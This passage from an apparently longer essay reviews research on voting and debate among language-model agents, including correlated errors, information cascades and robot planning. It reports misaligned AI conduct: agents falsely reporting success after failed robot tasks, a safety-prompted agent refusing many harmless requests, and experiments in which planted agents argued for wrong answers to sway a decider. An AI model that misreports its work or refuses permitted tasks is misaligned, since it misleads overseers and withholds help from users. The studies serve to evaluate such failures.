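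When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Plurality voting works best when wrong answers are scattered, as Wang and colleagues assumed for runs of one model, but wrong answers from different models are far less scattered than random choice would produce.

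Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models agree on their errors. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rose by 13.5 points on Helm and by 5.0 on HuggingFace.

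In one extreme case on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that the models are different.

This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It is also uninformative for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong agents always agree. For the soup robot's question about the bowl, the error correlation is more useful.

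### Nine judges worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation in a panel of nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

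The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli then simulated judges that voted independently but had the same error rates and typical confusions as the real ones at low, medium and high difficulty. The simulated panel was right on about 94% of the pairs.

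All nine judges were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on less than one pair. On 29 of the 51 pairs where all nine were wrong, they also gave the same wrong label, so unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. The vote failed on 280 pairs in total, and in most of these at least one judge had the right answer but was outvoted.

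The result was similar on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a test of choosing the better of two responses. The panel had between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, and its best member beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 hardly changed the correlation. Asking for written reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

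The annotators disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the shared errors may not be errors. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes.

Kohli estimates that human annotators are much less correlated, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes depending on the dataset. This comparison favors the humans, because Kohli drew ten labels per pair at random from all annotators, so the estimate can't capture habits that two particular people share, and because the same annotators had defined the right answers. People may well be more independent than these models, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

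### Does a different developer help?

How strongly errors correlate depends most on whether the votes come from repeated runs of one model or from different models. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four approve-or-reject tasks similar in form to the question about the bowl, such as whether a program is correct or whether evidence supports a claim. Each model judged every item three times at a temperature of 0.7. The latent correlation between runs of one model had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and voting among the three runs improved accuracy by almost nothing. The correlation between open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.59. With a correlation of 0.59 and a competence of 0.8, the error-floor formula gives a maximum accuracy of 86%, however many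 agents vote.

Language models also share errors in numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, analysed 2.51 million answers by 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi problems. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two runs of the same model and 0.59 between two different models. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this tendency explained only about a sixth of the error shared by runs of the same model. Averaging 30 runs reduced a model's typical error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

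Choosing models from different developers does little more to reduce shared mistakes than choosing different models from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were with each other. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found a clearer benefit from using different developers among 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true.

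| Study | Runs of one model | Same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai (latent correlation) | 0.84 | – | 0.59 |
| Chen, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | – | 0.42 |
| Chen, mixed standard tests | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder test | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli | – | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | – | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

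The numbers are comparable within a row but not between rows, because the tasks, the models and sometimes the type of correlation differ.

Even the drop from 0.36 to 0.26 bought little. Gorbett and colleagues split the chance that two agents are both wrong into a part that comes from their error rates and a part that comes from correlation. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and error correlation *r*,

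$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two agents are each wrong on 20% of tasks, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of tasks on which both fail from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering each agent's error rate to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiment, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, while two from different families both accepted 8.9%. These two percentages come from simple classifiers that read each verdict from the model's internal activations. With another type of classifier, models from different families shared slightly more of these errors than models from the same family.

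The same paper offers a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each agent separately about a claim and its opposite, such as that a bowl is microwave-safe and that it isn't. If two agents accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset. It misses errors where agents accept the same false claim and reject its opposite, which are arguably more dangerous for a robot.

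### Better models share more of their remaining mistakes

Hossain and colleagues compared a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, with five small open-weight ones. On 400 pairs of responses, the leading models averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, while the small models averaged 66% with a correlation of 0.20. Voting raised the small models' accuracy by about 4.5 points, to 70.5%, and the leading models' by about one point, to 93.3%.

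Despite their higher correlation, two leading models would both be wrong less often than two small ones. With these averages, the formula above gives about 5% of the pairs for the leading models and 16% for the small ones. The share of a model's errors that another model repeats does grow with accuracy.

One likely reason is that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the hard ones. Yet when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by how the small models did, the correlation between leading models on this test stayed the same. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on one question in a hundred, this would explain few of the errors of a model with 66% accuracy, but it could account for an eighth of the errors of a model with 92%, and good models would all be marked wrong on the same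 questions.

A low correlation between two models' errors can also be misleading. With error rates of 8% for a leading model and 34% for a small one, the correlation could not exceed 0.41 even if the small model repeated every mistake the leading one made. The average correlation for such pairs here was 0.07, which is therefore further from independence than it looks. Adding the five small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three best models alone had only 1.4 effective votes but reached 93.3%.

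### When every model is wrong

Chen measured the all-wrong rate, the share of problems that every model gets wrong, for 67 models from 21 providers, including Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Every model failed 17 (5.2%) of 330 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. The best single model solved 83.6%, so no vote or verifier that picks among these models' answers could beat it by more than about 11 points. In competitive programming, 18 models all failed 5 of 63 problems.

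The limit seemed to disappear on graduate-level science questions. Chen had complete answers from 52 models to 130 questions of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, and for each question at least one model was right. Scientific knowledge may vary more between models than mathematical skill does. But the difference could also come from the format, since the science questions were multiple choice and the mathematics problems required a worked-out answer.

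Chen removed the options from the science questions and had the models write their own answers, which a panel of five LLMs graded. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete grades (12.7%), compared with about 0% on the multiple-choice version of the same questions.

Lucky guesses explain much of this. If 52 models chose at random among four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is about one in three million. Real models don't guess independently, but a single lucky guess is still enough to keep a question from counting as one that every model got wrong, even though it wouldn't win a vote. The open limit in science is therefore weak evidence of what voting could achieve there.

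The same caution applies to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, compared with 84.3% for the majority vote and 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But 15 random guessers would include a right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the 98.4% does not by itself support the paper's interpretation that the models collectively know the answers but voting can't recover them.

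In that study, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is its stronger evidence that models make the same mistakes. Models of similar ability also resembled each other more than models from the same maker did. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

Several of the hardest questions were unfair. Two were about a government resolution whose text the models had not received, and no model got one of them right. Another was about a court ruling issued after the models were trained.

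### Where mixed panels do better

Mixing models improves accuracy when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three samples from the best model with a panel of three different models, drawn from six with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

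Mixing models of unequal strength did harm. Chen also formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 such models. On average, a panel's vote scored 2 points below its best member on a mix of standard tests and 10 points below on the harder MMLU-Pro.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar gain for estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team using only the best model. In their other study, a mix of five models did beat its best member, so such gains are possible but not reliable.

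It also helps to know which models are likely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this from unrelated text. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. Compressing them together saves space wherever one text repeats patterns from the other. They then removed the similarity that remained after shuffling the characters, which reflects only length and the mix of letters.

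Pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22, so the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. Panels of five models chosen for their diversity still gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels, 11.4 per 100 questions compared with 12.7. Part of the drop came from panels abstaining when no answer got three votes, but correct answers also rose, from 71.6 to 72.4.

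In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, which used 300 pairs of responses that differed in safety, a mixed panel did best. The vote of all eleven models was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68% for the vote of the three leading models and 71% for those three models on average. The leading models' advantage over the others mostly disappeared on this task, and mixing should help in that situation.

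Voting can also improve accuracy a little when the panel consists of the strongest models. On the bioengineering questions in *BioEVAL* (2026), the best model and a vote of the top three both scored 90.0%. Votes of the top five and the top seven both scored 91.1%.

### From text questions to robot plans

All of these measurements come from text tasks, most with a short answer that software can mark. None involved a robot, and Tieman and Markou leave agents that use tools to future work. We can't assume the correlations would be the same for a robot in a kitchen, because, as the formula for runs of one model showed, they depend on the questions as much as on the models. The same models could have a correlation of 0.9 on one robot's tasks and 0.3 on another's.

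The correlation between models' errors may well be higher in robot planning than on benchmarks. Most benchmark questions contain the information a model needs to answer them, but a robot's agents often share a scene description that is incomplete or wrong, and using different base models does not correct it.

Writing a plan is also more like answering an open-ended science question than choosing among four options, so Chen's experiment suggests that a panel will sometimes have no good plan to choose from. But a plan can go wrong in many ways. One agent may leave the microwave door open while another forgets the spoon, so faulty plans might differ from one another more than wrong answers on a multiple-choice test do. This is an open question, and multiple-choice benchmarks can't settle it.

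Repeated runs of one model were more alike than different models wherever researchers compared them directly, and this ordering seems the safest finding to carry over to robot planning. Five runs of one model with a correlation of 0.9 give 1.1 effective votes, while five different models with a correlation of 0.4 give 1.9, provided the models are similarly good at the robot's tasks.

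## What happens when agents see one another's answers?

The models in the studies above answered separately, so their shared mistakes came from their training or from the questions. Once agents read one another's answers, an agent can also copy a mistake that it would not have made alone. Hiding the answers prevents copying but does not correct a false belief that every agent already holds. A designer can record each agent's answer before the exchange to see which errors were already there and so were not copied.

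### How one agent can end up with three votes

Suppose five agents each answer the question about the bowl correctly with probability 0.7. If they answer independently, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If two of them instead copy the first agent's answer, that answer always has at least three of the five votes, so the panel is right only as often as the first agent, 70% of the time.

If only one agent copies, the panel is right 78.4% of the time, the same as a panel of three independent agents. One copier therefore lowers accuracy as much as removing two agents would.

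The agents' individual records don't show this, because each of the five is still right 70% of the time. The effective number of votes also overstates the benefit of voting. With two copiers, three of the ten pairs of agents always agree and the other seven are independent, so the average error correlation is 0.3. That gives the panel 2.3 effective votes, although it is still no more accurate than one agent.

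### How a cascade starts

Perfectly rational agents can end up copying too. *Steering the Herd* (2025) uses the classic model of this, which the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992. As the paper describes it, agents choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

Suppose that each of the soup robot's agents has its own camera view of the bowl, which points to the right answer with probability 0.7:

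1. The first agent has only its own view to go on. Say it votes yes.
2. The second agent also votes yes if its view agrees. If its view points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, and we assume that it follows its own.
3. Suppose the first two both voted yes, and the third agent's view points to no. The two votes reveal two pieces of evidence for yes, against its one for no. The odds in favour of yes are (7/3)² × (3/7) = 7/3, a probability of 0.7, so the third agent votes yes against its own evidence.
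4. The fourth agent knows that the third would have voted yes whatever it saw. It learns nothing from that vote, faces the same choice as the third agent did, and votes yes as well. So does every agent after it.

This is an *information cascade*. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) proves step by step that, with ties broken this way, agents follow their own evidence until one answer leads by two votes, and ignore it from then on. Take the agents in pairs. Both are right with probability *p*² and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². Otherwise their votes cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The probability that the cascade settles on the wrong answer is therefore

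$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} \approx 0.155$$

When agents vote in turn and see the earlier answers, the panel is right at most 84.5% of the time, however many agents join, while 13 independent agents would be right 93.8% of the time. A vote of 13 to 0 can reflect only what the first two agents saw. With five agents, the difference is small. The majority is correct 81.9% of the time when they vote in turn and 83.7% when they vote separately.

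### Do language models follow the crowd?

They often do. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent make a decision after reading the answers and reasons of five others. The experimenters secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table gives the deciding agent's accuracy in two of the tests:

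| Agents arguing for the wrong answer | GPT-4o, science and mathematics | o4-mini, social bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 27.8% |

The bias questions gave too little information to single anyone out, so the right answer was "unknown". OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, got almost all of them right until the dishonest agents formed a majority.

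The quality and length of the arguments mattered as well as their number. As the deciding agent, Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% on a broad knowledge test when three dishonest agents ran on the same base model, and 22.6% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. On bias questions whose text contained the answer, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about ten points when a single dishonest agent wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence.

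These figures probably overstate how readily an agent defers to the others, because the prompt told the deciding agent to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". If three of five agents give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is always wrong, whereas GPT-4o still found the right answer in 41.2% of cases, so the figures don't show that counting votes would be safer.

Agents can herd even when none of them lies. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) ran 168,480 agents on 13 models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. Each agent picked four songs from a list of 48, read the lyrics and recommended the ones it liked. Some agents chose without information about the others. The rest saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and half of these agents also saw the most popular songs listed first.

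When songs were ranked by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who chose alone did, in all 13 models. By a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, recommendations moved about four times as far from the independent ones as in a similar 2006 experiment with people. That comparison is loose because the people listened to different songs and the agents only read lyrics. The experiment also measures herding rather than error, since musical taste has no correct answer.

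More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. The paper attributes this to later agents adopting the first one's decision. But the high agreement could also come from training, because models that would all give the same answer separately would produce the same figures without copying.

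### What an agent can learn from the others

Letting agents talk before they vote can also help. Suppose two of three agents have only the text "grey plastic bowl", while the third has also read a label on the base that warns against microwave use. The agents vote two to one for the microwave, and no method of counting those votes can recover the warning. If the third agent mentions the label before the vote, all three should vote no.

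An agent can also point out a flaw in the others' reasoning. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents continue a sequence of prime numbers. Two answer 17 because of faulty arithmetic, and the third correctly answers 13. After they exchange their reasoning, the majority answer becomes 13.

In their measurements, such exchanges raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 43% to 79% on the knowledge test MMLU and from 3% to 54% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, rose only from 62% to 63% and from 70% to 72% on the same tests. Llama probably adopted the answers of stronger agents rather than learning to solve half the AIME problems by reading a few solutions. Adopting those answers makes the weak agent more accurate, but asking only the strong agent might work just as well.

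Ruan and colleagues argue that software should not act on the first majority that forms, because majorities can flip. Their system, Aegean, waits until enough agents agree and the agreement has lasted. Its guarantees assume that an agent that reads several solutions can match the best of them, which the agents in Ko and colleagues' experiment often failed to do. Stable agreement can also be wrong, since a cascade can produce it.

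### Does debate beat a vote?

In a *debate*, agents answer a question, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own over one or more rounds. A vote usually follows. *Debate or Vote* tested whether the talking adds anything, using five runs of one model on seven benchmarks that ranged from arithmetic to medicine:

| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
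|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

When every Qwen agent read all the other agents' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of debate to 70.5% after five, which was below a single agent's accuracy. Three GPT-4 agents did about equally well with and without debate. Debate did better on some tests, including medical questions when the agents played roles such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% against 82.4%).

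Earlier studies reported that debate beats voting, but this result may be partly due to how their software extracted the final answer from an agent's text. With one of these older extraction methods, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When the agents marked their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored higher, at 94.0% compared with 88.7% for debate.

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why debate adds so little. It treats an agent's belief like an urn of coloured balls. Suppose every agent's urn holds seven balls for the right answer and three for the wrong one, so that each agent answers correctly with probability 0.7. All five agents then read all five answers, and each adds one ball to its urn for every answer. On average 3.5 of the answers are right, so the expected share of correct balls is

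$$\frac{7 + 3.5}{10 + 5} = 0.7$$

If four agents happened to be right, the share rises to 0.73, and if only two were, it falls to 0.6. But the average stays the same in this round and every later one. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

The theorem is about each agent's belief, and the panel's vote can still get worse. In this example, the vote's accuracy falls from 83.7% before the exchange to 82.6% after one round, because all five agents have added the same balls and are now more likely to be wrong together.

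In the experiments with Qwen, the agents' average accuracy did stay nearly flat from the first round of debate to the fifth on four of the seven benchmarks. But the first exchange sometimes changed accuracy. On arithmetic, a Qwen agent working alone was right 81% of the time, while agents in a debate averaged only 54% in the first round, a loss the urn model doesn't explain.

It also ignores the reasons behind the answers, since each answer adds one ball no matter how good the argument for it is. Several replies address this omission. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that debate raises expected accuracy if agents also report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that criticise what they read, as long as their criticism tends to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via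 Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate is more accurate than the initial majority vote.

So the disagreement comes down to whether right answers persuade more than wrong ones, and by how much. Let *a* be the chance that a discussion corrects an agent that was wrong, and *b* the chance that it misleads one that was right. Average accuracy rises only if

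$$(1-p)\,a > p\,b$$

At a competence of 0.7, discussion improves the agents' average accuracy only if its chance of correcting a wrong agent is more than 2.3 times its chance of misleading a right one. At 0.9, the ratio must exceed nine, because more agents start with right answers and can be misled. This may be why *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding a weaker agent to a debate with a stronger one can produce worse answers than no discussion.

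*Debate or Vote* also tried to protect correct answers by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, or adopt the majority's answer 30% of the time. These changes raised Qwen's average in debate to as much as 76.3%, just below the 76.9% from a plain vote.

### Voting and consensus after a discussion

Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared ways of ending a discussion. Three Llama 3 agents with different expert roles talked and then either voted or kept revising one solution until enough of them agreed. The agents always had at least some discussion before voting, so the study doesn't compare voting with and without discussion.

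With the 8B model, consensus beat voting by 1.3 to 4.9 points on three tests of knowledge. On the three reasoning tests, voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus forces agents to check one another's facts, while voting lets them pursue different lines of reasoning. But the groups also talked for an average of 1.4 rounds before reaching consensus and 3.4 before voting, so the decision rule may not explain the whole difference.

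One voting method let agents approve as many solutions as they liked. The agents were so agreeable that they often approved all of them, and 59% of the discussions ended without a decision.

The most useful results for a designer come from experiments on StrategyQA that varied what agents could see. Normally the first agent proposes a solution and the others tend to refine it. Having every agent write its own first draft raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when the agents also stopped exchanging messages and saw only the solutions from the previous round. It fell slightly with more rounds of discussion and rose slightly with more agents.

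### Debate in robot planning

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Socratic Chain-of-Thoughts (SocraCoT) Reasoning Method*, Bot and Xu (2025) used a structured debate to control a simulated Tiago robot, which had to find an object in an office and stop within a metre of it. One run of GPT-4o broke the task into steps. A second looked for ways the steps could fail and revised the steps. A third wrote the robot's control code, and a fourth reviewed it.

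Two observers timed each attempt and gave it one point for success, half a point if the robot reached the object but stopped at the wrong distance, and none otherwise. Across 20 attempts, five for each of four objects, the debate scored better than asking for the code directly. But so did asking the model to plan step by step, and Bot and Xu call their findings on the debate inconclusive. Both methods took considerably more time and tokens than asking directly. The experiment didn't compare the debate with a vote and couldn't easily have done so, because each agent revised the previous one's work, which left no separate plans to vote on.

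In *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2025), several agents debate whether a household robot should carry out an instruction at all. A separate critic scores their arguments for logic, evidence, clarity and attention to risk, and the agents then revise their judgments until they all agree. If they don't reach agreement, a majority vote decides. The tests include pairs of instructions, such as putting a ceramic bowl or a metal bowl in the microwave.

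In simulation, with GPT-4 throughout, MADRA refused 92% of unsafe instructions and completed 73% of safe ones. A single agent with a safety prompt refused 85% and completed only 32%, because it also refused many harmless requests. MADRA's improvement is large, but it also adds a memory of successful plans and a two-level planner, and the comparison doesn't include a simple vote among the same agents. The critic seems to matter a lot, since performance dropped sharply when a weak model judged the arguments of strong ones.

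*Beyond Single Models* (2025) used debate among language models to detect ambiguous requests to a robot. Debate improved the results of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B but lowered those of Gemma2-9B, which was right 80.0% of the time on its own. The debates led by Mistral-7B, though successful, were still less accurate than Gemma2-9B alone. Each debate also took 22.5 to 28.1 seconds, which is a long wait for a robot deciding whether to ask a question.

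### When should the agents talk?

Voting before talking preserves whatever independence the agents had at the start. The software has to collect every answer before it shows any, since showing even the first one can start a cascade. But a vote reduces everything an agent knows to a yes or a no, so the warning on the label in the example above is lost.

If the agents talk before they vote, the label can change the outcome, but so can a confident mistake. The final votes still carry independent information to the extent that agents change their minds because of new facts or better arguments rather than because of how many others disagree. It helps if each agent writes down its own answer before the discussion, which also gives the designer a record of who changed an answer.

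In a third procedure, each agent reports what it has observed, such as the wording on the label, but not its verdict, and then votes privately on the pooled evidence. In the cascade model this removes the problem entirely, because every agent's evidence reaches the others. Thirteen agents who shared their camera evidence would be right 93.8% of the time. The agents can still interpret the pooled evidence independently, but they all depend on it, so one false observation can mislead the whole panel.

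When Kaesberg and colleagues let agents share their reasoning but not their solutions, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 6.4 points and the final answers became more alike. A chain of reasoning probably reveals its conclusion even if the agent leaves out the final answer. Sharing only observations might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

Five runs of one base model that read the same line of text have no private observations to exchange. Talking could expose or spread flaws in their reasoning, and on current evidence they should vote before they talk. Discussion is more promising when the agents know different things, for example when one has read the label and another sees the bowl through a second camera.

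## Which robot failures can a vote over plans not remove?

A vote over plans corrects a mistake only if enough agents avoid it, so it cannot remove errors caused by a faulty camera that all the agents rely on. It also cannot prevent a gripper fault that occurs after the vote, while the robot is carrying out the plan.

| Where the fault lies | Example | What a vote over plans can do |
|---|---|---|
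| Camera or detection program | The text calls a metal bowl plastic | Very little, because every agent reads that text |
| Instruction | The kitchen has no microwave | Help, if agents can vote to decline |
| Planning | Some plans leave the door open | Outvote the faulty plans |
| Vote counter | The software drops a valid plan | Nothing |
| Gripper | The bowl slips | Nothing, unless the plan includes a second attempt |
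| Final check | The robot reports warm soup that is cold | Nothing, because the vote is over |

### One scene description for every agent

If the detection program overlooks the microwave, the agents receive the same text they would in a kitchen without one. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond when an instruction doesn't match the listed objects. They gave 12 models an instruction and a list of the objects in a simulated home, and asked what goals the robot should achieve. In some of the 2,574 prompts, the instruction mentioned an extra object that wasn't in the scene. In others, the list lacked an object the task required, or described an unrelated scene.

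The table shows how often the goals included the missing objects in VirtualHome, one of the two simulators:

| Model | Extra object in the instruction | Required object missing | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.5% | 36.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 31.1% | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2% | 45.5% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 8.3% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |

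The larger models mostly ignored an irrelevant extra object, but when an object the task needed was missing, they often planned to use it anyway. Rates were much lower in the other simulator, BEHAVIOR, where the instructions spelled out simple movements. There, GPT-4o's rate for scenes unrelated to the task was 9.9%, and Claude's was zero.

Goals that named only objects in the scene could still be wrong. When the instruction was to turn on a washing machine and the scene had none, one model's goal was to turn on the shower. Feedback that named the missing objects helped only partly. Llama-3-8B still included them 25% of the time in unrelated scenes, and Qwen-14B 42% of the time.

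In these tests the object list was accurate, so the models made the mistake themselves. A vote could correct it on tasks where most agents notice the problem. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test votes, and the models are old, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current panel would do.

A detection error is harder to fix. If the detection program misses a microwave that is there, an agent that sensibly declines leaves the soup cold, while one that assumes a microwave without evidence is right by luck. No voting rule can distinguish an absent microwave from an overlooked one, so the robot has to look again. A wrong label is worse still, because agents that read "grey plastic bowl" have no reason to suspect an error.

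*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists other instructions that a robot shouldn't simply carry out. Several objects may fit the description, the task may require an ability that the robot lacks, or the demands may contradict each other. The robot should then decline or ask, so the agents need to be able to vote for that. Suppose three of five agents reply that there is no microwave and the other two submit the same impossible plan. Software that counts only plans would choose the impossible one by two votes to none.

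### When the plan is right and the grip fails

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, measured how much the planner matters when something physical goes wrong. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a red block and place it in a marked zone. Meta's Llama-3 wrote the plan for half of the attempts, and a fixed script supplied the standard steps from the block's true position for the other half. Joy paired each Llama-3 attempt with a scripted one that had the same starting position, fault and random seed.

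| Condition | Pairs | Successes with Llama-3 | Successes with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed sensor reading | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Arm sent to the wrong position | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay and slipping grip together | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 33 |

The two planners succeeded on the same 33 pairs and failed on the same 27. The delayed reading put the block 2.5 cm too high, which did no harm because the gripper opens 8 cm wide. Joy had asked for delays of up to 1.5 seconds, but the simulator had stored only half a second of history, so the test doesn't cover delays longer than half a second. In the third fault, the software shifted every target outward by at least 7 cm, and neither planner could compensate.

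Such a perfect match is less surprising than it sounds, because the random seed determined which lifts would slip and Llama-3's plans worked whenever there was no fault. Better planning had nothing to correct. The study covers only one simple task and one old model, but it clearly illustrates the limit on voting, since a panel that unanimously chose Llama-3's plan would also have succeeded 33 times.

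Fifteen more pairs tested a fault that a panel might fix. The software damaged Llama-3's written plan, for example by deleting a required field, and a format check then rejected the plan. Llama-3 failed all 15 attempts, while the script, which bypasses the text format, succeeded in all 15. With several agents, the robot could discard the damaged plans and use an intact one, as long as the damage occurred before the vote and didn't affect every plan.

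Planning can also help with a slipping grip if the plan allows another attempt. Suppose each lift fails 27% of the time, the lowest slip probability Joy set. With up to three independent attempts, the robot lifts the bowl 98% of the time, if the bowl survives the falls. Joy notes that this requires a routine for grasping the object again. The robot must also detect that the bowl has slipped.

### Agents that report success after failing

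In Shaji and colleagues' tests, every model that failed sometimes reported success anyway. DeepSeek V3.1 was the extreme case, reporting success after every failed swap of the mug and the cube. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model that never failed, completing all 34 of its attempts.

A false report can also affect later tasks. The robot's software stored each attempt with the agent's own verdict, and the agent could consult these memories the next time. Shaji and colleagues suspect that wrongly labelled attempts explain why Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse on the swap once it had memories. Some agents refused to start a task because they believed they had already finished it.

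Even with a camera, agents can misjudge whether a task is done. The survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's Astra wrongly judged that a mug was hanging on a peg because the two overlapped in the image. If three agents used that image to vote on whether the task was done, they could easily all make the same mistake, so a view from the side would be more useful than two more votes.

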